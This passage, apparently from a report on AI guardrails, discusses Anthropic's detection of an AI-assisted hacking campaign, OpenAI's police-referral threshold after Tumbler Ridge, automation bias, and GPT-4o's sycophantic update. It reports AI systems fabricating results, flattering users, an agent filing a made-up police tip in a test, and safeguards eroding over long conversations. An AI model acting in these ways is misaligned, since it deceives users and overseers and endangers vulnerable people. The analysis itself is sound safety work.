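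Anthropic attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack but does not give the exact trigger. The pattern it describes is visible only across multiple requests. At the peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several a second. It worked on several targets at once and resumed its campaigns over several days. Far more data went into Claude than came out, which suggested that it was sorting stolen material.

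During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified the authorities and, where it thought appropriate, the organisations affected. Banning each account immediately protects the next victim, but it also warns the attackers before investigators have found their other accounts. Anthropic has not published how long the group was active before anyone noticed, which would be the best measure of how well its monitoring worked.

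Outside specialists doubted parts of this account. *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Goodin, 2025) quotes Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group, who did not believe that attackers could get models to comply so often when everybody else gets refusals and invented answers. Others compared the operation to hacking tools that had been around for years. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could use to check the account or search their own networks.

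Anthropic's own findings support some of this scepticism. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check everything. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the claim of "thousands of requests per second" in its summary.

The 80–90% figure is an estimate from activity logs that only Anthropic can read, and it shouldn't carry much weight. The case for monitoring accounts doesn't depend on it, because the individual requests would have looked just as harmless even if people had done half the work.

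### What Anthropic's 2026 threat reports add

Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators found them. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they organised the AI's work rather than by their technical skill. An investigator who ranks cases by how expert the questions sound will therefore probably look at the wrong ones first.

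Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from espionage to a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they don't show what ordinary misuse looks like.

One case suggests that sharing information is less useful than it used to be. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, if any did, rewrite it until it passed. Against such a group, the technical indicators that critics wanted in 2025 might go out of date within days. Companies can still share patterns of behaviour, which are harder to change.

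Vetting customers does not stop attackers who steal a genuine customer's access. In one case, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole API keys, the passwords a company's software uses to call an AI model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such attacks appear in the provider's logs under the genuine customer's name, so the provider can spot them only by noticing a change in that customer's behaviour.

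Anthropic found misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models in only one of these cases, which involved illicit distillation. It attributes the lack of misuse to the models' safeguards, at least for cyberattacks. But Fable had been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended, few people had access to Mythos, and a threat report includes only the abuse that someone detected.

### Tumbler Ridge

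On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teaching assistant at a school before killing herself. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reported later that month that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

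OpenAI staff had reviewed the account after an automated system flagged it. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the shooter had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. According to Mother Jones (2026), the company's leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral, decided against it and banned the account. It contacted the police only after the shooting.

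The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT because she used a second account, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but found this account only after her name became public.

In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarised new allegations from Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised the attacker about weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies with her in the months before the attack. If any of those conversations took place after she was banned in June 2025, the ban did not even keep her off ChatGPT.

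In June 2025, OpenAI's threshold for referring a case to the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Cheng and Jones report that OpenAI did not refer the case mainly because it had found no credible or imminent planning.

OpenAI has since relaxed the test. O'Leary writes that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, the means or the timing with ChatGPT, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account.

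In her letter of 26 February 2026, she also wrote that work on the new criteria had begun "several months ago", so some of the changes may have come before the shooting. If they did, reviewing the accounts OpenAI had already banned might have brought this one back to someone's attention. Whenever a company lowers its threshold, it should check its closed cases against the new one, starting with the most serious.

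Nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. They had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. A warning about gun violence might have changed how they saw her, or they might have recorded it without acting on it. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* reports that a coroner's inquest is due to examine what happened. The police investigation was still open in July.

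OpenAI's Sam Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors later filed 30 more, according to the law firm Edelson's website. British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the case depends on a duty to warn that no court has yet applied to an AI company.

### When to tell the police

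A lower threshold for calling the police, the obvious lesson from Tumbler Ridge, will send officers to the homes of more innocent people. Many people write about violence without planning any, including novelists and people with frightening thoughts. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* records OpenAI's argument that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers turn up unannounced. Such a visit could also be dangerous for somebody in a mental health crisis.

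Privacy is another objection. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* describes a Florida woman whom prosecutors charged in 2026 after Anthropic's staff reviewed her conversations with Claude and contacted the police. She had reportedly used Claude as a diary, unaware that staff could read it. The critic who raises this objection works for Proton, which sells a private AI assistant, but his concern is reasonable. If people expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop mentioning violent thoughts to it, so it can't direct them to help.

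Children may have the most to lose if users fear that talking to a chatbot could bring a visit from the police. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* cites an Australian study which found that children may feel more comfortable telling a chatbot about sexual abuse than telling a responsible adult. A child with that fear might tell neither the chatbot nor an adult.

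These objections apply more to automatic reporting than to the kind of referral that OpenAI rejected in 2025. Staff had read that account, and some of them wanted to call the police. OpenAI later took the view that the account should have met the threshold, which suggests that the old test relied too much on a user spelling out a plan. But software should not decide alone whether to contact the police. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI agent sent a made-up witness tip to a police website for murder cases.

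Outsiders can't yet judge whether the new threshold is better. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or over two a day, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. Outsiders would also need to know how many accounts staff reviewed, how often the police found a real danger, and how many referrals led to a visit that helped nobody. OpenAI plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027, which may provide some of this information.

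David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants one national threshold for all AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). A common threshold would at least stop companies from setting their own based on their fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. A person would still have to apply it to conversations that are often ambiguous.

A company also has options besides banning a user or calling the police. When OpenAI closed the first account, it could no longer see what the user did until it found the second, and a banned user stops getting referrals to crisis services from that account. If someone seems troubled but has no clear plan, it may be safer to keep the account open with tighter limits and have a trained person monitor it. OpenAI is moving partly in this direction, with more cautious answers after warning signs and new ways to intervene earlier, but it also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations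 in which a user fixates on violence.

The invented pharmacy should have its own rule for such messages before the first one arrives. If a customer writes that he will poison his brother on Saturday, the pharmacist on duty calls the police. A customer who asks three times in a week which of her tablets are dangerous together may be careful, confused or suicidal, so a pharmacist should phone her that day. The rule should state who decides at night and what that person may disclose. Whoever decides should write down their reasons, even if they choose not to call.

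## Keeping people from relying on the system too much

Banning accounts does not stop honest people from trusting a system too much. A driver who looks at his phone while the car steers itself means no harm, and neither does a lawyer who files an AI's draft without reading the cases it cites, but both are partly to blame because they had a duty to check. When a provider has designed a system for users to supervise, failing to supervise it is good-faith misuse. A customer who follows a wrong answer she had no way of checking has not misused the system. Guardrails therefore need to keep users like the driver and the lawyer checking, and to make sure the system is right when users like the customer can't check it.

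### How a reliable system teaches people to stop checking

People usually check a new tool carefully. If it keeps being right, checking takes time and finds nothing, so they check less and are more likely to miss a rare error.

Automation bias leads people either to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it, according to a review of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that Parasuraman and Manzey drew together studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and explained this bias as a matter of limited attention. On that view, busy people direct their attention where it seems to be needed, and a system that is nearly always right doesn't seem to need it, so overreliance is not mainly laziness.

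Suppose pharmacists at the invented pharmacy check the assistant's answers before customers see them. One answer in 500 is wrong, and the pharmacists catch four-fifths of these errors. At two minutes per answer, a pharmacist reads for almost 17 hours, on average, per error. Now suppose the provider halves the error rate to one in 1,000, and the pharmacists, who see fewer mistakes, catch only half of them. The share of answers that reach customers wrong would rise from one in 2,500 to one in 2,000, so the more accurate model would do slightly more harm.

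People's trust in the system should match how often it is right on the kind of question they are asking. Making them distrust it could lead them to ignore good advice.

### Experiments on people checking AI advice

The clearest measurement comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

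| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages don't transfer to a real clinic, because a product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use. Errors in a real clinic are rarer, which may make them harder to catch.

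Training also mattered in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation in which 20 trainee radiologists judged written breast-imaging cases. Those with the higher level of training had roughly a tenth of the odds of falling for the bias (odds ratio 0.09), though with so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely (presumably in odds), while wrong advice made decisions less accurate than those made without help.

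Adding a doctor to a good model does not reliably improve on the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a work on second opinions from language models, reviews three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. The third, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, tested the AI both as a first and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but again did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Average scores on set cases are a poor guide to rare, dangerous errors, or to what a doctor notices about the patient in the room, so these results do not show that doctors should be left out.

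Some evidence suggests that people do not always rely on AI too much. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not (P = 0.81), so the doctors were apparently not copying its assessments. The test could not show what they would have done with a wrong assessment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job.

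Laboratory figures probably overstate how often professionals defer to a machine at work. But people still rely too much on machines when the stakes are high, as in driving and litigation.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. The driver must supervise it constantly and take over when necessary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly on. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes about half of them, for example because data were missing or another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable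 driver misuse" apparently played a part.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of 109 frontal crashes with good enough data, the hazard was visible for five seconds or more before impact. In 82% of 135 incidents, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. Yet the drivers had satisfied Tesla's own attention monitoring. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that in 11 crashes NHTSA examined earlier, the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last few seconds. Having hands on the wheel doesn't show that a driver is watching the road.

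NHTSA blamed a mismatch between Autopilot's weak monitoring of drivers and how much the system did and how easy it was to switch on. When drivers tried to steer, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. Other makers' systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed, which let the driver stay involved. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" led drivers to trust the system too much, whereas competitors used words such as "assist".

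These findings don't show that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add controls and alerts. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because repaired cars had crashed and the agency's own first tests raised concerns. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes, too few to tell whether the recall reduced the crash rate. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Drivers who want to look at their phones are probably the least likely to leave such a setting on.

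### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against it, according to ifeng Tech's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the American outlet Electrek.

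Tesla has appealed, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports the appeal because, it says, the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla, saying that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. They want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. The victims' side replies that the jury had enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).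 The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

Tesla has a strong point about McGee, because any driver should know not to search the floor for a phone at that speed. The jury apparently agreed, since it assigned Tesla only a third of the fault. But NHTSA's findings make it hard to argue that Tesla could not have expected such behaviour. Blaming each driver after a crash also does little to prevent the next one, whereas a manufacturer can change how every car responds when its driver looks away.

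### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. By November 2026 it held more than 2,000 decisions, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in the database for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October.

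Worldwide growth may have stopped. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of decisions fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, although newly found decisions could still raise those counts. But in Canada the number rose from 104 in all of 2025 to 146 in less than nine months of 2026 (Droit-inc, *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA*, 2026). These counts can't be converted to rates, because nobody knows how many people use AI to write court papers that contain nothing invented.

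Penalties vary widely. Of Vaquill's 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction. Where courts ordered a payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer in a New York trademark dispute who filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. After the judge warned him, he cited another invented case. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment against his client, who lost the whole case, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59.

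Warnings have not ended this for several reasons. About 59% of the American entries involve people who represent themselves, and they may never hear what courts have told lawyers. Knowing about the danger also doesn't make checking quicker. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the incorrect account of the cases in place.

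Low error rates also make careless checking look safe. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1, now an old model, invented 6.57% of its citations in a controlled test. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 74% chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.9343²⁰), but a lawyer who checks only three of them has an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.9343³).

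People who switch to a specialist tool still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products that look up real documents before answering. A second professional does not always catch the errors either. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in a case that Charlotin lists under both "Prosecutor" and "Judge". The listing records two invented cases and two misrepresented ones.

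Software can do part of the checking. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a tool that compares citations with the more than 18 million in its collection. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors, 53% of which were fake citations. The tool would catch many of these. Another 26% of the errors misdescribed real cases, and Hicks says that catching those still takes a careful read.

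### What each guardrail asks of the user

Guardrails against overreliance differ in how much they depend on the person whose attention is already failing.

| Guardrail | What the user has to do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Remember it and act on it every time | People stop noticing it |
| Stated uncertainty | Check the answers marked as doubtful | The system can be confident and wrong |
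| Forced check | Do part of the work before continuing | It takes time, and people learn to click through |
| Attention monitoring | Keep showing signs of attention | The signs can be there without the attention |
| Refusal outside the supported domain | Nothing, except find help elsewhere | The system may not recognise the boundary, and users lose some good answers |

A warning is the easiest of these measures to add but also the easiest to ignore, so it should not be the only protection against a serious harm. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased overreliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easier than doing the whole task. Fluent reasoning might only make a wrong answer more convincing, so the invented assistant should instead show the relevant sentence from the medicine's leaflet beside its answer, where a customer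 can compare the two in seconds.

Forced checks have better support. According to the same review, asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces overreliance. The check has to make people think about the relevant decision, for example by having them type the name of the medicine they want to stop rather than tick a box marked "I have read this."

Refusal suits cases the system can recognise. NHTSA counted 145 crashes in which a Tesla left the road in slippery conditions. Tesla advised against using Autopilot in those conditions, but the cars let drivers use it anyway. The invented assistant can recognise most questions about pets or chest pain and pass them on. It will sometimes send away a customer it could have helped, which is acceptable when the question is about chest pain but probably not when it is about hay fever.

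### Making a pharmacist's review work

Companies often offer human review as the final protection, but it works only if the reviewer would notice the error. Suppose pharmacists at the invented pharmacy review the 10,000 riskiest answers each week, of which 20 are wrong. Pharmacists who judge each case for themselves and catch 99% of errors miss about one every five weeks. If they defer as often as the least experienced radiologists did, they miss about 80%, or 16 a week, though the pharmacy can still truthfully tell customers that a pharmacist checked the answer.

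A reviewer first needs enough time to check each answer. At two minutes each, 10,000 answers take 333 hours, which is a week's work for about nine full-time pharmacists. If head office pays for only three, each answer gets 40 seconds, which is enough to see whether it reads well but not whether it is right. The pharmacy would do better to have the assistant refuse some questions so that the pharmacists can review the remaining answers properly.

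The pharmacist also needs information that did not come from the assistant, namely the customer's own words and the medication record. If the assistant overlooks the customer's blood thinner and its summary says she takes no other medicines, the pharmacist can't catch the mistake by reading the summary. A second AI model can't catch it either if it works from the same summary.

Finally, the pharmacist needs the authority to overrule the system. She should be able to change or withhold an answer without asking a manager, and she should not be penalized if doing so makes her miss an hourly target. Bengio and colleagues report that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. But holding a pharmacist accountable for errors she had 40 seconds to find lets the company blame her without helping her catch them.

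For the most dangerous questions, such as those about pregnancy, children's doses or combinations of medicines, the review could run like this:

1. The pharmacist sees the question and the medication record, without the assistant's draft.
2. She records a short verdict: safe, unsafe or needs a doctor.
3. The screen then shows the draft. If it disagrees with her verdict, she looks up the point before anything goes to the customer.
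4. She sends, corrects or withholds the answer, and notes why if she changed it.

This takes longer than approving a draft, so it is better suited to a few hundred questions a day than to all of them. It still depends on her knowledge, because she and the assistant can make the same mistake.

The pharmacy can test the review by planting wrong drafts in the queue and blocking them from reaching customers. If pharmacists catch 35 of 50, the review catches about 70% of errors of that kind. The planted drafts also make errors more frequent, which gives pharmacists a reason to keep looking. A low overrule rate is much weaker evidence, since it could mean that the assistant is good or that nobody is reading the drafts. If the catch rate for a type of question stays low, the assistant should stop drafting answers to it and pass those customers to a pharmacist.

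## Catching harmful model behaviour before and during release

A pharmacist who reviews an AI assistant's draft answers can correct individual errors, but she is less likely to notice that this month's model agrees with customers slightly more often than last month's. Such a change can harm people who use the system as intended, and it can reach all of them at once when the provider replaces the model, so the guardrails against it belong in the release process.

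### Six steps in a release

For a new version of the invented pharmacy's assistant, a careful team might work in this order:

1. Run behaviour tests. The team writes conversations that would expose a particular bad habit, decides what counts as a failure, and sets a pass mark before seeing any results. In one test, a customer says she feels well and wants to stop her epilepsy tablets, and she insists when the assistant disagrees.
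2. Let experts try it. Pharmacists talk freely to the new version for a few days and write down whatever bothers them before anyone shows them the test scores.
3. Give one named person a veto. The chief pharmacist can stop the release even if her only reason is that several colleagues dislike how the assistant talks.
4. Release it to a small share of customers. Each customer stays on one version, so that the team can follow people who come back.
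5. Measure harm as well as satisfaction. The pharmacy counts how many customers on each version stop an essential medicine within a month of a conversation, and a pharmacist reads a random sample of chats.
6. Rehearse the return to the old version. The team practises switching back and times it. The old version may be unable to read notes that the new one has saved, which is better to discover in a rehearsal.

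*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) illustrates the first step. In each of its 16 test cases, a simulated user's delusion gradually escalates over 12 turns. Language models score how much the tested model's replies confirm the delusion and enable harm, and whether they offer a safety intervention. The cases come in pairs, one explicit and one implicit, so a model that reacts only to alarming words should do worse on the implicit cases.

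A small release limits the damage, but the team may miss rare harms. If 1% of the invented pharmacy's customers get the new version, it handles about 10,000 conversations a week. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 63% chance of appearing at least once that week. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000, the chance is only about 10%, although a full release would cause ten cases a week. The pharmacy should therefore expand in stages and check for harms at each one. Each stage should also last long enough for delayed harms to appear, because a customer who stops taking her blood-pressure tablets may feel fine for months.

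### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these steps in place when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, but had to withdraw it within days. The update was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as single-mindedly pursuing human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

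OpenAI updates a model partly by reinforcement learning, as in its safe-completion training, but it scores each answer by combining several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves.

The April update combined changes to the model's use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had found each change beneficial by itself, but it initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more agreeable.

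Invented scores show how several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user approval has a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are:

honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

Flattery scores higher than honesty once *w*, the weight on approval, exceeds one-third. A single change that gives approval a weight of 15% leaves honesty ahead, 0.755 to 0.645. Three such changes together raise the weight to 45%, which puts flattery ahead, 0.735 to 0.665. Testing each change separately would not reveal this reversal. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so outsiders can't check how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed.

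Before the release, OpenAI's checks gave conflicting results:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, including those on behaviour | No launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Comparison between versions with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the update | It measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use |
| Hands-on trials by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style |

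The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but had not yet made its research on related problems part of the launch process. It went ahead with the launch despite testers' unease because the quantitative results were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

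The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use over the next two days and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. A slower release would have exposed fewer users to the problem, but might not have revealed it sooner if the team had kept looking at the same measures.

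OpenAI then changed its rules to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user comparison looks good. It also added sycophancy tests to the launch process, promised to give more weight to hands-on trials, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It now announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

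These rules address the actual mistake, but OpenAI didn't name anyone who could stop a launch over the objections of the people who want it. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several personalities. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure than an instant rating, but a user who enjoys flattery may remain satisfied with it over the long term and may choose the personality that flatters him.

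### Why approval could not reveal the harm

People often like being told that they are right, so in this case the harmful behaviour raised the score. Suppose 1,000 of the invented pharmacy's customers ask whether they can stop taking their blood-pressure tablets because they feel well. The old version tells them to keep taking the tablets and talk to a pharmacist, and 600 give it a thumbs-up. The new version tells them that they know their own bodies best, and 850 give it a thumbs-up. Asking a million customers would only make the pharmacy more confident in the wrong version.

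Ratings also come too early, since the customer rates the response years before she has a stroke. Some of the people at risk can't judge a response well, such as a man in a manic episode who has just been praised for his plan to spend his savings. His wife will share the debts but can't rate the response.

OpenAI's user comparison had another weakness. The company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to help train the update and to help judge it. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, whatever else it has learned.

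Approval data still has some use. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback helped the company discover the problem over that weekend. But a thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

Other popular measures have the same flaw. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success, but said the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Someone dependent on a chatbot also returns daily. Warmth is no better as a measure, according to *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), which recommends asking whether a reply enables harm. In one of its simulated crises, a chatbot validated the user's suicidal thoughts but also gave the numbers of crisis lines, so it would have passed a test that only looked for those numbers.

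Some harm doesn't appear in any single reply. *It is the journey not the destination*, a clinical viewpoint, describes users who lose sleep, withdraw from other people and use a chatbot compulsively, although none of the chatbot's messages is overtly unsafe. To detect this kind of harm, a provider has to look at how people use the system over weeks.

### Safeguards that weaken over long conversations

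Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. That month, the company admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but break its rules after many more messages. The classifiers that should block such answers sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also publicly described difficulty maintaining safety over a conversation.

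Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users were in distress and how far an update to GPT-5 had improved its responses. All the figures in this table are the company's own:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Fall in poor responses in real use | Fall in poor answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated test score, before and after |
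|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) cites Sam Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users for that month, so even 0.15% of users is about 1.2 million people.

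The improvements are harder to interpret. OpenAI set its own standard for what counts as a "poor" response, and the clinicians who judged the answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The company gave no starting rate for real use, so a 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. The automated tests do have starting rates, but OpenAI chose difficult cases for them, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of ordinary conversations about suicide.

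OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that further work had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. If the 50% figure means the share of safe responses rose by half, that share can't have started above 67%, so the new test must have been much harder than the one with the 95% result, or at least very different. Neither result measures how often ChatGPT fails in real long conversations.

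The May update also carries warnings from one conversation to the next. A separate model writes short factual notes about serious risks, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. Better behaviour within a single conversation isn't enough, because a user can open a new chat. In OpenAI's tests, the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistake could lead ChatGPT to wrongly treat someone as a risk for as long as the note lasts.

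### What independent tests found

The most direct measurement comes from Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They inserted 400 statements, some of them suicidal, at different depths in therapy transcripts and synthetic ones, and asked 49 models and eight clinicians to identify the suicidal ones. They scored the answers with F1, which is high only when a reader finds most of the suicidal statements and raises few false alarms. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns, while the models scored lower when the statements came later in the conversation. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns, so a safeguard can weaken and still do better than clinicians at this one task.

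Among the 12 best models, what people had said earlier explained the decline better than length alone. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the loss in therapy transcripts, but only 38% in an adversarial context. A deployer can do this easily, though it may help less with choosing a reply than with classifying a statement.

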